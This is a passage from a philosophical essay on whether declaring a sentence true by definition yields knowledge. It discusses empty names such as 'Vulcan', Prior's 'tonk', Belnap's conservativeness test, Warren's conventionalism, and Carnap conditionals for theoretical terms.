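This affects what the declaration can protect a speaker from. On Sainsbury's theory, the astronomer's 40% stays in the "false" column. The bookmaker promised her a refund if her sentence turned out to have no content, so he owes her nothing if there is no planet, because the sentence is then false.

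### What survives of the dilemma

These outcomes refute the claim that a declared sentence must express either a truth or nothing. But they do not undermine the argument against treating the declaration as a source of knowledge, because that argument needs only the weaker claim that S(f) does not express a truth if no suitable meaning exists. Horwich, Sainsbury and those who think that sentences with empty names express nothing can all accept this. If the speaker has no assurance that a suitable meaning exists, she has no assurance that her sentence is true, whichever of them is right about what it expresses when the declaration fails.

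If listeners keep the old meanings of her words, or if acceptance alone can give a word a meaning, the speaker loses even the guarantee that her sentence is true if it says anything. She can still be certain that if f has a meaning that makes S(f) true, then S(f) is true, but that is trivial. Boghossian's original account of the logical words already included the necessary caution, since he said that such a word means "that logical object, if any", which makes certain inferences valid. To conclude that the inferences are valid, a thinker must also know that such an object exists.

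Hale and Wright's best cases are harder for the argument, because in them a speaker might establish by reflection that her stipulation is free of faults. She would then have a good reason to believe S(f), but it would come from her reflection as well as her declaration. Hale and Wright require less of her than this. They say that a speaker should be able to lay down a good definition without any further work to justify it, which seems to mean that it is enough for the stipulation to be free of faults, whether or not she has checked. But Frege laid down his axiom about classes in good faith, and a speaker who lays down a sound axiom without checking it has made the same kind of declaration. Having declared her axiom true will not help her find out whether it is faulty like his.

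## What happens to the other sentences of the language?

An astronomer who adopts the name "Vulcan" will use it in other sentences besides the one she declared analytic. In early 1860 her notebook might contain these:

1. Mercury's perihelion moves 38 arcseconds per century more than the known planets explain.
2. Lescarbault reported a dark spot crossing the Sun on 26 March 1859.
3. Vulcan causes the excess.
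4. Vulcan is closer to the Sun than Mercury is.
5. Lescarbault's spot was Vulcan.
6. A planet will cross the Sun between 29 March and 7 April 1860.

If there is no such planet, and if sentences with empty names express nothing, then sentences 3, 4 and 5 all have no content. Neither does "If Vulcan has a moon, then Vulcan has a moon", which looks like a truth of logic. The reason is the one behind Hale and Wright's generality requirement. A word has to contribute its meaning to every sentence in which it can sensibly appear, so if it has no meaning to contribute, none of those sentences has content. On Sainsbury's theory, sentences 3, 4 and 5 do have content, but all of them are false.

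This makes it easy to overestimate how safe the notebook is. Suppose the astronomer is sure that Lescarbault saw the planet if there is one, so she gives each of the three "Vulcan" sentences a 60% chance of being true. The three are either all true or all false, so the probability that at least one is true is also 60%, and it would stay at 60% if she filled the notebook with sentences about Vulcan. If the three were independent, it would be 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%.

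Sentences 1 and 2 are safe because they don't contain the name. Le Verrier had described the excess precession without mentioning Vulcan, so it was still there for Einstein to explain after astronomers gave up on the planet. Sentence 6 doesn't contain the name either, so it keeps its content, but the astronomer believed it only because of what she believed about Vulcan. Her declaration therefore affected what she was willing to say in words she already used.

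### The Parable of Hemlock

People also declare sentences analytic when every word in them already has a use. The word then won't end up meaningless, but it may lose the meaning it had. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Parable of Hemlock* (Read the Sequences). As Socrates raises the cup of poison, an onlooker wonders whether it will kill him. A student of philosophy replies that all men are mortal by definition and Socrates is a man, so his death is a logical certainty. Socrates drinks and nothing happens, so the student concludes, just as confidently, that Socrates is not a man.

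Both of the student's arguments are valid. However, the bystanders had thought they could tell that Socrates was a man because he wore a toga, spoke Greek and had red blood. Those signs were good evidence as long as "man" meant a kind of creature that people recognise by them. Once the definition includes mortality, they are not enough, and Yudkowsky points out that even human DNA would not settle the matter. Somebody would have to see Socrates die before concluding that he had been a man.

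Suppose the onlooker has no doubt that Socrates is a man in the ordinary sense, and is 95% sure that he is mortal. If "man" comes to mean "man in the ordinary sense who is also mortal", her probabilities change as follows:

| | Ordinary meaning of "man" | Mortal by definition |
|---|---|---|
| "If Socrates is a man, he is mortal" | 95% | 100% |
| "Socrates is a man" | 100% | 95% |
| "Socrates is mortal" | 95% | 95% |

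The definition moves the doubt from one premise to the other, so the conclusion is no more certain than before. The student reaches 100% only by taking the higher figure from each column, which uses "man" in two senses in one argument.

Yudkowsky also explains why the validity of the student's argument doesn't help the onlooker. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the argument is valid whether or not Socrates is about to die. It would help her more to remember that the last thirty people she saw drink hemlock soon fell over. But she recognised those people by their clothes and speech, so this evidence is about men in the ordinary sense.

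The new definition also affects sentences that have nothing to do with poison. Suppose a city has a law that lets every man speak in court, and a census of its men. The census takers counted men by looking at them, so the census no longer shows how many men there are. The court also can't tell whom to admit, because everyone who asks to speak is still alive. If the citizens had always used "man" this way, the student's declaration would have changed nothing, but they would never have had good grounds for calling a living person a man.

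In *Logical Conventionalism*, the philosopher Jared Warren describes "the translation mistake", which is to assume that a sentence still says the same thing because its words are the same, even though speakers have changed the rules for using them. Warren is defending the view that logic is a product of linguistic convention, and he raises the point against critics who think that people could give up a conventional truth without changing what it means. The point applies equally to someone who adopts a new conventional truth and leaves the rest of her beliefs as they were.

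### Tonk

A speaker can introduce a logical word by laying down rules of inference for it. For "and", what logicians call the introduction rule lets her infer "A and B" from A and B, and the elimination rules let her infer A, and likewise B, from "A and B". Many philosophers think that anyone who has learned to follow these rules knows what "and" means.

In a short article of 1960, "The Runabout Inference-Ticket", the logician Arthur Prior attacked the idea that any such pair of rules gives a word a meaning. His example was "tonk":

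- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

Each rule looks familiar. We can infer "A or B" from A, and we can infer B from "A and B". But together they lead from any sentence to any other:

1. Mercury orbits the Sun.
2. Mercury orbits the Sun tonk Mercury has a moon. (from 1, by introduction)
3. Mercury has a moon. (from 2, by elimination)

The same two steps that yield the false sentence "Mercury has a moon" would also yield "Mercury has no moon", so anyone who reasons with "tonk" has to accept a contradiction. Neither sentence contains "tonk", and there was no problem with either until somebody introduced it.

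The introduction rule for "tonk" preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true whenever A is, and the elimination rule preserves truth only if B is true whenever "A tonk B" is. For both rules to be reliable, B would therefore have to be true whenever A is, for every choice of A and B, which is impossible in a language that contains both truths and falsehoods. No discovery about the world could make the rules for "tonk" reliable, though the rules for the abusive word "boche" would be reliable if all Germans were cruel.

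### Belnap's reply

The logician Nuel Belnap answered Prior in "Tonk, Plonk and Plink" (1962). He thought rules could define a logical word, but only if they fit the existing practice of deducing some sentences from others. Without "tonk", nobody can deduce an arbitrary B from an arbitrary A. The rules for "tonk" would allow this, so Belnap concluded that there is no such connective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* describes him as equating a connective's existence with its rules being a conservative extension of the existing logic.

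To define this precisely, let L be the old language and L⁺ the language that results from adding a new word and its rules. Let Γ ⊢ A mean that speakers of L can deduce A from the sentences in the set Γ, and let Γ ⊢⁺ A mean that speakers of L⁺ can. The addition is conservative if and only if:

for every set Γ of sentences of L and every sentence A of L, if Γ ⊢⁺ A, then Γ ⊢ A.

A new word may let speakers of L⁺ prove many sentences that contain it, but it must not let them deduce an old sentence from other old sentences unless they could already do so without the word. "Tonk" fails this test. If Γ contains only "Mercury orbits the Sun" and A is "Mercury has a moon", speakers can deduce A from Γ with "tonk" (Γ ⊢⁺ A) but not without it (not Γ ⊢ A).

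"And" passes the test. If a speaker who has established A and B infers "A and B", and then infers A from that, she only gets back something she already had, so she can skip both steps. With "tonk", the corresponding steps take her from A to a B that she may have had no reason to believe.

A conservative addition can't introduce a contradiction into a consistent language, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, including old ones that speakers could not previously prove. But a consistent addition may not be conservative. For example, "The Moon is f" isn't, because it implies that the Moon exists. Hale and Wright call such a stipulation "arrogant", because nobody can justifiably affirm it without further empirical work.

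Hale and Wright's definition of conservativeness is slightly weaker than the formal one. Someone who adds numbers to a language used only to describe physical objects can prove "There are at least a million things", which contains no new words. By the formal definition, that alone would make the addition non-conservative. Hale and Wright count only new commitments about the things that speakers already recognised, so the addition is acceptable if it lets nobody prove anything new about how many physical objects there are.

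Belnap noticed a loophole in his own reply, which is that the rules for "tonk" might be compatible with some other notion of consequence. As Romero Rodríguez explains, "tonk" makes every sentence provable only if deduction is transitive, meaning that if B follows from A and C follows from B, then C follows from A. *The Meaning of Tonk* explores the philosopher David Ripley's system, in which the two "tonk" steps remain available but people can't always combine them. "Tonk" is then conservative. But ordinary proofs use one result to reach the next, so a speaker who protected her old sentences in this way would have to give up many of the arguments by which she had established them.

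### Rules that give back too little

Some odd words also satisfy conservativeness. One is Hale and Wright's quantifier "%", whose rules require a proof about every number but allow conclusions only about even ones. Adding it proves nothing new in the rest of arithmetic, because anything a speaker can infer from a "%" sentence already follows from what she had to prove to assert it.

"Tonk" and "%" both violate harmony. "Tonk" allows conclusions that the grounds for a "tonk" sentence don't support, while "%" allows fewer conclusions than its grounds support. Hale and Wright therefore deny that the rules for "%" give it a meaning.

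It seems better to say that "%" has several suitable meanings and no rule to choose between them. Both of its rules are perfectly reliable if it means "every number", and equally reliable if it means "every even number" or "every even number and also 9". In this way "%" resembles "dommal", the invented word that applies to all dogs and only to mammals.

Belnap wanted the rules for a connective to determine a unique role for it as well as being conservative, and the uniqueness requirement deals with this kind of case. To test for uniqueness, we introduce two copies of a word with the same rules and check whether each copy implies the other. "And" passes, because from "A and₁ B" we can infer both A and B, and from these we can infer "A and₂ B". Two copies of "%" fail, because from "%₁x, x has a successor" we can infer only the even cases, and those alone don't entitle us to assert "%₂x, x has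 a successor".

Warren discusses a similar connective, "tink", which has the introduction rule of "and" and the elimination rule of "or". A speaker may infer "A tink B" only from A and B together, but she may conclude from it only what follows from A and also follows from B. Defenders of harmony say that she must be entitled to infer A from "A tink B", which would make "tink" another word for "and". Warren replies that people who knowingly refuse to draw this inference have made no mistake, and that an interpreter should find a meaning that fits what they do, however exotic.

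### Has everyone's meaning changed?

Inferentialists hold that rules of inference give logical words their meanings. Until recently, nearly all of them responded to "tonk" by restricting which rules can do this. Hale and Wright say that no meaning could make the stipulation for "tonk" true. If they are right, line 2 of the proof about Mercury is meaningless and can't support any conclusion, and the old sentences keep their meanings.

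Warren rejects every such restriction. He holds that any rules people really follow as the basic rules for a logical word are automatically valid in their language, including the rules for "tonk". In English, reasoning from "2 + 2 = 4" to "Saul Kripke is Plato" is still a mistake. But people who really followed the "tonk" rules would have changed their use of every sentence so much that each became something like a logical truth. Their language would carry no information about the world. Warren calls it silly and useless for most purposes, but not mistaken.

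In *Talking with Tonkers* (2015), Warren names this language "Tonklish" and argues that it seems to refute him only if we translate it into English word for word. "Mercury has a moon" is true in Tonklish, but there it does not mean that Mercury has a moon. The philosopher Sider sums up the position the same way in *Warren's Conventionalism*, his notes on Warren's book *Shadows of Syntax* (2020): adding "tonk" makes every sentence true, but the sentences no longer mean what they used to. This fits the rules for "tonk", which can be reliable only in a language that doesn't mix truths with falsehoods, because Tonklish has no falsehoods.

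On either account, an astronomer learns nothing about Mercury from the proof that it has a moon. If "tonk" is meaningless, the proof breaks down at line 2, and if Warren is right, line 3 is true but is no longer about a moon. Warren's account is more striking for anyone who hopes to learn things by declaration, because every sentence his speakers utter is true by convention, yet they can no longer tell one another anything.

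Warren doesn't think a declaration alone could cause this. Somebody can stipulate that "dog" means cat, but unless he also changes how he uses the word, it still means dog. Similarly, a logician who writes down the rules for "tonk" and still denies that Mercury has a moon has not begun to speak Tonklish. Button (2015), in *Knot and Tonk*, makes a related distinction between languages we study and languages we use. We can study languages containing "tonk" as formal objects without harm, but we must refuse to add it to the languages we use.

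It may even be impossible to adopt "tonk" in a language like English. Warren thinks our practice includes rules for rejecting sentences as well as accepting them. Somebody who followed the "tonk" rules would have to accept sentences that her other rules require her to reject, and he compares doing both to catching and missing the same bus. He denies that this impossibility restricts which rules can have meaning, because it concerns only what speakers are able to do.

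### When two logics share a language

A good logical word can do the same kind of damage as "tonk", an obviously bad one. In a 1982 article, J. H. Harris developed a surprising consequence of Belnap's test for uniqueness. If two sets of logical words obey the same rules, and the rules apply to every sentence of a shared language, then the two sets become equivalent, which philosophers call "collapse".

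Take the two main accounts of "not". In classical logic, every sentence of the form "A or not A" is true. Intuitionists, who think that a mathematical claim is true only if there is a proof of it, do not accept this for every A, because for some questions we may have neither a proof nor a disproof. They also refuse to infer A from "not not A". But both sides share two rules. If assuming A leads to an absurdity such as 0 = 1, they infer "not A", and from A together with "not A" they infer anything at all. Suppose an intuitionist adds her classical colleague's word to her language, writing "not₁" for the classical word and "not₂" for her own:

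1. not₁ A (assumption)
2. A (assumption)
3. 0 = 1 (from 1 and 2, since A and "not₁ A" together imply anything)
4. not₂ A (since assuming A led to 0 = 1)

So "not₁ A" implies "not₂ A", and a parallel argument shows the converse. Since the two words are now interchangeable, she can infer A from "not₂ not₂ A" and prove "A or not₂ A" for every A. These are claims in her old vocabulary that she used to think she had no right to.

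So adding classical "not" to an intuitionist's language fails Belnap's test, although most mathematicians use the word every day without trouble. Whether an addition is conservative depends on what people could prove before they made it, so we can't use the test to decide which of two rival logics is correct. The intuitionist could protect herself by refusing to apply her rules to sentences that contain "not₁". Warren can't recommend this, because he thinks our logical rules are open-ended, meaning that they still apply when we add new sentences. He can still say that the classical logician and the intuitionist each speak correctly in a separate language.

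Philosophers have since applied the collapse argument to the word "something". Eli Hirsch thinks that many disputes about what exists are not substantive, because "something" could have several meanings, all of them obeying the usual rules. One party says that there are chairs, and that any collection of objects makes up a further object. Another says that the only material objects are living things and particles without parts. Hirsch thinks we could speak a language in which either party's sentences were true. The usual objection puts both meanings into one language:

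1. Something₁ is a chair.
2. Call it *a*. Then *a* is a chair.
3. So something₂ is a chair.

The reverse argument works too, so it seems that the sentences can't differ in truth value after all. Sider (2023), in *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance*, reports that the philosopher Cian Dorr found many hidden difficulties in this version and proposed a better one. Instead of mixing two languages, Dorr compares the meanings themselves. He treats a meaning for "something" as a function that takes a concept, such as being a chair, to a proposition, such as that something is a chair. Let O and U be two such functions, and let c be any concept:

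- By the introduction rule for O, being c entails being such that O(c) is true.
- By the elimination rule for U, whatever being c entails in this way, U(c) entails too. So U(c) entails O(c).

Exchanging O and U gives the converse, so they always yield equivalent propositions.

Sider tries to answer this argument on behalf of philosophers like Hirsch. He suggests that they deny that both meanings obey the introduction rule for every concept. Particles can be arranged in the shape of a chair without making up anything the second party counts as an object. So being a chair does not entail that there is a chair in that party's sense of "there is". The rule does hold for everything the party recognises, and Sider thinks this is enough to explain how its members ordinarily reason. If he is right, the two meanings remain distinct because the rules they share are weaker than they seemed.

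Sider also considers stipulations that appear to bring new objects into existence, such as the stipulation that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. One possible explanation of how this ensures that directions exist is that the stipulation changes what "there is" means, selecting a sense in which there are directions. Rival principles about numbers, each consistent by itself but inconsistent with the others, could then all be true in different senses. Hale and Wright, who defend such stipulations, have emphatically rejected this explanation.

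The stipulation would certainly affect a great many other sentences. If someone had said "There is nothing except lines and points", the stipulation would make her sentence false, although she had learned nothing about lines or points. Like the student who redefined "man", she would have to reconsider every sentence that contained "there is", "nothing" or "all".

### Knowing that an addition is conservative

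A speaker can sometimes prove that her declaration is harmless. If she stipulates that "lupina" means "female wolf", she can replace "lupina" with "female wolf" throughout any proof and get a proof in her old vocabulary. This shows that the addition is conservative, but the method works only for abbreviations.

For "and", the speaker can use the argument about detours. To turn it into a proof, she has to show that every deduction that uses "and" to get from old sentences to an old sentence can be rewritten without it. Logicians show this by reasoning step by step about deductions of every length, which requires logic, very probably including the word "and", and a principle much like mathematical induction. This is a good way to compare two well-understood systems. But if the declaration was meant to give her her first knowledge of logic, the speaker can't yet carry out the proof.

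The stronger the axioms a speaker declares true, the harder it is to show that they are conservative. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An addition that is conservative over a consistent language must itself be consistent. So if she declares the axioms of such a theory true, she can't show that they are conservative using only that theory. She needs mathematical assumptions from elsewhere, and then we can ask how she knows those.

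Thinking hard about the declared sentence will not always reveal the damage either. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence of standard logic, whether it is contradictory. Yudkowsky gives a milder example on Read the Sequences. He settles whether 29,384,209 is prime when he adopts the axioms of arithmetic and decimal notation, but he still has to work out the answer. A speaker's declaration likewise settles at once what she can use it to prove about old matters, but she may take years to discover what that is.

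Hale and Wright's view that a good stipulation needs no prior check avoids the circle, but it doesn't help a speaker tell which stipulations are good. Warren avoids the question by holding that any basic rules people follow are valid, whether or not they are conservative. But his view does require that people be able to follow the rules, and Sider asks how we know which rules meet this condition. To find out whether anyone could follow new rules alongside the old ones, we would apparently have to use logic to work out whether the combined rules ever require us to accept and reject the same sentence.

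## Can a conditional declaration avoid the risk?

Hale and Wright's Victorian policeman could introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" by declaring true either "Jack the Ripper is the perpetrator of this series of killings" or the conditional "If anyone singly perpetrated these killings, it was Jack the Ripper". The first is arrogant in Hale and Wright's sense, because he cannot justifiably affirm it without finding out whether there was a single killer. He can affirm the conditional without investigating, because it does not commit him to any view of how the victims died.

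However, the conditional is safe only if a name can be meaningful without a bearer. Suppose the astronomer of 1860 declares "If a planet inside Mercury's orbit causes the excess, Vulcan does". On the view that sentences containing empty names have no content, this expresses nothing if there is no such planet, just like "Vulcan causes the excess", so the conditional form doesn't avoid the risk.

Hale and Wright recognise this and rely on Gareth Evans's view that a name introduced by a description keeps its meaning even if nothing fits the description. They find it implausible that, if nobody had murdered the women, people who considered sentences about the Ripper would only have seemed to be thinking. This fits the argument for calling "Vulcan causes the excess" false rather than empty. If Evans is right, the astronomer can be certain of her conditional.

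### What makes a declaration arrogant

Hale and Wright hold that a definition can sometimes ensure that a word stands for something, as well as give it a meaning. Defining "lupina" as "female wolf", for example, gives the new word everything a common noun needs. But a speaker can be arrogant even if she avoids names. If she adds "Something is a lupina" to her definition, the combination is arrogant.

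They prefer a suggestion they owe to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, that a definition may only lay down what it would take for something to be what the new word stands for. The speaker can do this with conditionals of two forms, where A and B are sentences she already understands:

- A → S(f), so that A is enough for the truth of S(f)
- S(f) → B, so that S(f) is enough for the truth of B

But conditional form is not enough, since the rules for "tonk" can also be written as conditionals: A → (A tonk B) and (A tonk B) → B. Hale and Wright therefore add that the stipulations must be conservative when taken together.

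The damage is harder to spot in an example from Boghossian. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture connects two kinds of mathematical object, elliptic curves and modular forms. Andrew Wiles had to prove a large part of it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone introduces the word "flurg" with two rules: every elliptic curve is flurg, and everything flurg can be correlated with a modular form. These rules imply the conjecture. The conjecture is true, so the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, but nobody could have become entitled to believe it by introducing a word.

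Hale and Wright allow that a stipulation can be conservative if its apparently new consequences already followed from what people accepted, even if nobody could deduce them. But they say someone must recognise that they already followed before anyone is entitled to the stipulation. This is an important exception to their view that a good stipulation needs no prior work.

Boghossian's remedy is to make the whole declaration conditional on there being a suitable property. The speaker can say that if some property belongs to every elliptic curve, and only to things that can be correlated with modular forms, then being flurg is such a property. If the conjecture is false, there is no such property, and her declaration doesn't commit her to one.

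### Safe but uninformative

A speaker who introduces a new predicate f by declaring "The Moon is f" commits herself to the Moon's existence. The commitment is easy to miss because it comes from the familiar words "the Moon" and not from f. She can remove it by declaring "If the Moon exists, then it is f" instead, but this hardly defines f.

Hale and Wright think the trouble with the conditional is that it fails their generality requirement, since it gives the speaker no idea what would make "Saturn is f" true. They doubt that the trouble is how many interpretations it leaves open, although f could mean "orbits the Earth", "is broadly spherical" or "is largely composed of rock". Quine and others have argued that almost every word allows rival interpretations, and people understand those words well enough.

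They base this requirement on what it takes to understand any sentence. A listener has to understand the words and the way they fit together, both of which can occur in other sentences. Anyone who understands "The Moon is f" and "Saturn is red" already has what she needs to understand "Saturn is f". If she cannot understand it, she didn't fully understand "The Moon is f" either. A definition must therefore enable her to understand every sensible sentence that combines f with words she knows.

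Hale and Wright soften the requirement in two ways. Several definitions can meet it together, and a word need not make sense in every grammatical sentence. For example, nobody has to know what it would take for a Tuesday to be spherical. They admit that how general a definition has to be is a real question, but the conditional about the Moon is not general enough on any reasonable answer.

The conditional about the Ripper does much better. A policeman who hears it knows that "Jack the Ripper was left-handed" is true if one person committed the murders and was left-handed. This conditional describes what the name is to stand for, whereas the conditional about the Moon gives only one example of something that is f.

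### Splitting a theory in two

Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist defines "phlogiston" by declaring the theory of phlogiston true. No experiment could then show the theory false. The declaration also isn't conservative, because a useful theory has to yield new predictions in words people already understood. Hale and Wright conclude that the chemist should instead declare true a related sentence that she can keep even if the theory fails.

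Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, struggled to say which sentences containing theoretical words are analytic. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* quotes him recalling that for a while he feared he would have to count only logical truths as analytic. He found a better answer using an idea from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

David Lewis sets out the method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He begins with the theory as a single sentence, T(f), in which f is the new term and speakers already understand every other word. These older words need not describe observations. A much simplified theory of phlogiston might be:

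**T(phlogiston):** Phlogiston is a substance with weight, and a burning metal gives off phlogiston and takes in nothing.

Replacing "phlogiston" with a variable gives a pattern, T(x), that a substance may or may not fit. The theory then splits into two sentences:

- **The Ramsey sentence, ∃x T(x):** There is a substance with weight that a burning metal gives off while taking in nothing.
- **The Carnap conditional, ∃x T(x) → T(phlogiston):** If there is such a substance, phlogiston is such a substance.

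The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap conditional are together equivalent to the original theory. If phlogiston fits the pattern, then something does, which makes the Ramsey sentence true, and the conditional is true because its "then" clause is. Conversely, the Ramsey sentence is the "if" clause of the conditional, so the two together imply T(phlogiston).

The Ramsey sentence implies everything that the whole theory implies in the old vocabulary. The Carnap conditional implies only truths of logic in that vocabulary. If some substance fits the pattern, we can make the conditional true by letting "phlogiston" name that substance. If nothing fits, the "if" clause is false, and the conditional is true whatever "phlogiston" names. So the conditional is compatible with every situation people could describe without the new word, and a speaker can declare it freely.

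The Ramsey sentence needs evidence. It implies that burning makes a metal lighter, because the metal loses something with weight and gains nothing. But chemists found that what was left after burning weighed more than the original metal, because the metal had combined with oxygen from the air. So nothing fits T(x), and T(phlogiston) is false. The chemist can keep the Carnap conditional and still explain what she meant by "phlogiston", while reporting that there is none.

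A defender of phlogiston could respond by dropping the claim that it has weight. Whether he still means the same thing by "phlogiston" depends on whether that claim was part of its definition. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) argues that no clear line separates the assumptions that define a scientific term from those that do not. He thinks such terms are imprecise, but that this is normally harmless. The imprecision might matter to someone who hoped to know a Carnap conditional by definition, because chemists' practice might not settle which conditional defines the word.

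Chemists rarely make such declarations. Schwarz observes that someone who proposes a new theory of combustion does not stipulate that it is true, but at most implicitly stipulates that the new term stands for whatever fits its place in the theory. Philosophers reconstruct the definition afterwards.

### If nothing fits the theory

In *Implicit Definitions, Part 2*, Schwarz asks how the Carnap conditional can give "phlogiston" a meaning when nothing fits the theory. In that case the conditional is true whatever the word names, even if it names oxygen or the Moon. Lewis considers this too modest, since we say without hesitation that phlogiston does not exist. He adds a rule that if nothing fits a theory, its new term names nothing.

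Lewis also has to decide what the term names if several things fit the theory. The Carnap conditional implies that it names one of them but does not settle which, and Lewis would rather say that it names nothing. He cannot add this to the Carnap conditional, because together they would imply that at most one thing fits the theory. That is a claim about the world, which Lewis says should not follow from a rule about meaning. So he weakens the conditional to apply only if exactly one thing fits. The word "singly" restricts the conditional about Jack the Ripper in the same way.

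Requiring an exact fit would be too strict, as the errors in Le Verrier's figures for Neptune show. Lewis recommends treating a slightly weaker theory as the definition, one that is true of anything that fits the original closely enough.

As Schwarz notes, his rules amount to an explicit definition of "phlogiston" as the one thing that fits T(x). So the speaker is safe because, as with "lupina", she already understood a phrase that could replace the new word. But Hale and Wright valued implicit definition because it seemed able to introduce concepts that speakers had no other way to express. For scientific terms, at least, the safe version of the method does not seem to do this.

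### The inverse Carnap conditional

Hale and Wright describe another conditional that a scientist might use. They imagine an early physicist who does not know whether there are electrons, but can say what must be true of them if there are any. The general form is:

∀x(x = f → T(x))

In words, anything that is f fits the theory. Hale and Wright, who write # instead of T, first published this as the "converse-Carnap" proposal and renamed it the "inverse-Carnap" proposal in the 2001 reprint.

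They claim only that the inverse conditional has all the advantages they had mentioned, not that it is better than the Carnap conditional: it leaves the theory open to refutation, and a speaker can stipulate it without evidence. It handles phlogiston better, since it implies that nothing is phlogiston if nothing fits the theory. Lewis had to add a separate rule to get this result. But the inverse conditional never guarantees that the term names anything, even if the theory is true of exactly one thing.

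| | Carnap conditional | Inverse Carnap conditional | Lewis's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thing fits the theory | f names it | f names it or nothing | f names it |
| Nothing fits | Leaves open what f names, if anything | f names nothing | f names nothing |
| Several things fit | f names one of them | f names one of them or nothing | f names nothing |

The inverse conditional also depends more heavily on how we treat empty names. In standard logic every name stands for something, so "Something is phlogiston" counts as a truth of logic. If we substitute "phlogiston" for x, the inverse conditional becomes "If phlogiston is phlogiston, then T(phlogiston)". The "if" clause is certain, so the conditional yields the whole theory. A chemist who uses standard logic would thus be declaring the theory of phlogiston true. To make the declaration safely, she needs a free logic, such as the one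 Lewis takes from the logician Dana Scott.

### Accepting the whole theory

If Horwich is right that people give a scientific word its meaning by accepting the whole theory, whether or not the theory is true, scientists don't need to split their theories. Hale and Wright reply that his view explains how the theory could be false but not how anyone could reject it. If "phlogiston" means what it does because people accept T(phlogiston), then a chemist who stops accepting T(phlogiston) changes the word's meaning or leaves it with none, so she isn't denying what her predecessors believed. Hale and Wright think Horwich needs the Carnap conditional as much as anyone.

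This seems right about phlogiston, because chemists who believed in it could argue about it with chemists who did not. Both could accept that if burning bodies give off a substance of the kind described, that substance is phlogiston. They disagreed about whether there is such a substance. Boghossian makes a similar point about "neutrino", the name of a very light particle. A physicist can understand the word without believing that there are neutrinos, so she needs to accept only the conditional half of the theory. If only believers could use the word, she could not use it to ask whether they were right. Boghossian credits this view of stipulation as conditional to a later paper by Horwich himself.

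Horwich had earlier made two objections to the method. One was that if the new word is a predicate, the Ramsey sentence has to put a variable where the predicate was, and he doubted that this makes sense. Lewis avoids the problem by turning predicates into names of properties, so that "is F" becomes "has F-hood". Schwarz dislikes this solution because he thinks our everyday beliefs about pain commit us to people being in pain, but not to an additional abstract thing called pain.

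Horwich also thought that if Carnap conditionals define scientific terms, we would naturally expect definitions in logic and arithmetic to take a similar form. Nobody could then come to know the basic laws of logic by using them as definitions. Hale and Wright answer that he gives no argument for extending the method beyond science. Scientists need the "if" clause because experiments might refute the theory, and they do not expect experiments to refute logic.

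### What the speaker still knows

The astronomer can be certain of the Carnap conditional for "Vulcan" and still be only 60% confident that there is a planet. Her declaration avoids the risk because she has moved every claim about the planet into the Ramsey sentence, but for the same reason it gives her no information about Mercury.

She does know the conditional, and Lewis's account of the term easily explains how. "If exactly one thing causes the excess, then the thing that causes it causes it" is a truth of logic, and the definition allows her to replace "the thing that causes it" with "Vulcan". As with "lupina", she has to know the logic already.

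On Evans's view of names, the policeman knows something more surprising. If there was a single killer, he might have died in childhood, and another man might have committed the same murders. So "If anyone singly perpetrated these killings, it was Jack the Ripper" could have been false. Yet she knows that it is true without questioning any witnesses, which looks like special access to a fact about the world.

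Boghossian and Peacocke, in *Introduction*, discuss a similar sentence, "If something is uniquely F, then the actual F is F", which is a priori but not necessary. They point out that accepting such a sentence does not narrow down the possibilities, because it is true whichever one is actual. Similarly, the policeman's conditional will be true whatever he discovers about the murders, so it can't help him discover anything, and naming the killer does not rule out any suspects.

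The conditional still helps people who disagree about whether phlogiston exists to discuss the same question and see which evidence would answer it. It also lets them use a name as soon as they have enough evidence that something fits it. Once Galle had seen a planet near the predicted place, astronomers could say that Neptune was pulling on Uranus without further proof that the name applied. But the evidence came from Le Verrier's calculations and Galle's telescope, not from the conditional.

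### Words that conditionals presuppose

Conditional declarations cannot define every word. Boghossian recommends the conditional form wherever it is available, but he points out that a speaker needs "if" and "something" to state a Carnap conditional. She cannot make her acceptance of the rules for "if" depend on whether a suitable meaning for "if" exists, because she would already be using the word. Hale and Wright concede that their account cannot explain expressions for the conditional, since the definitions they recommend all contain a conditional.

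To avoid this problem, Williamson suggested that instead of accepting a conditional about neutrinos, a speaker could follow a rule that lets her infer T(neutrino) from any sentence of the form T(A). The rule contains neither "if" nor "something". Boghossian replies that a speaker who follows it is only attaching a new label to a concept she already has. To make her use of a word depend on whether something fits the theory, she has to be able to think that something does, which requires basic logical concepts.

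So a speaker who wants to gain her first knowledge of logic by declaration has to accept some rules unconditionally. Boghossian argues that this cannot be irresponsible, because she has no alternative. That may excuse her for relying on the rules, but someone with no alternative to a faulty rule would have the same excuse.

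## If the sentence is true, does the speaker know what it says?

Suppose a declaration succeeds, so that a suitable meaning exists, the declared sentence is true, and the speaker knows that it is. She may still not know the proposition it expresses. Rufino (2021), in *Fixação de Referência Descritiva e Privilégios Epistêmicos*, discusses a 1977 paper in which the philosopher Keith Donnellan illustrates this point. Someone who knows no Mandarin can know that a certain Mandarin sentence is true because a fluent and reliable friend has told her so. She then knows a fact about the sentence but may have no idea what it says.

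A speaker who declares a sentence of her own language true seems more likely to know what it says, since people usually understand their own words. But the sentence contains a word that had no meaning until she made the declaration. Whether she understands the sentence depends on what she learned from declaring it true.

### The stick in Paris

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines a man who stipulates that "one meter" stands for the length of a certain stick S in Paris at a certain time t₀. Kripke argues that "S is one meter long at t₀" is not a necessary truth, though it may look like one because it is the definition of a meter. The man can correctly say that if somebody had heated S at t₀, it would not have been one meter long.

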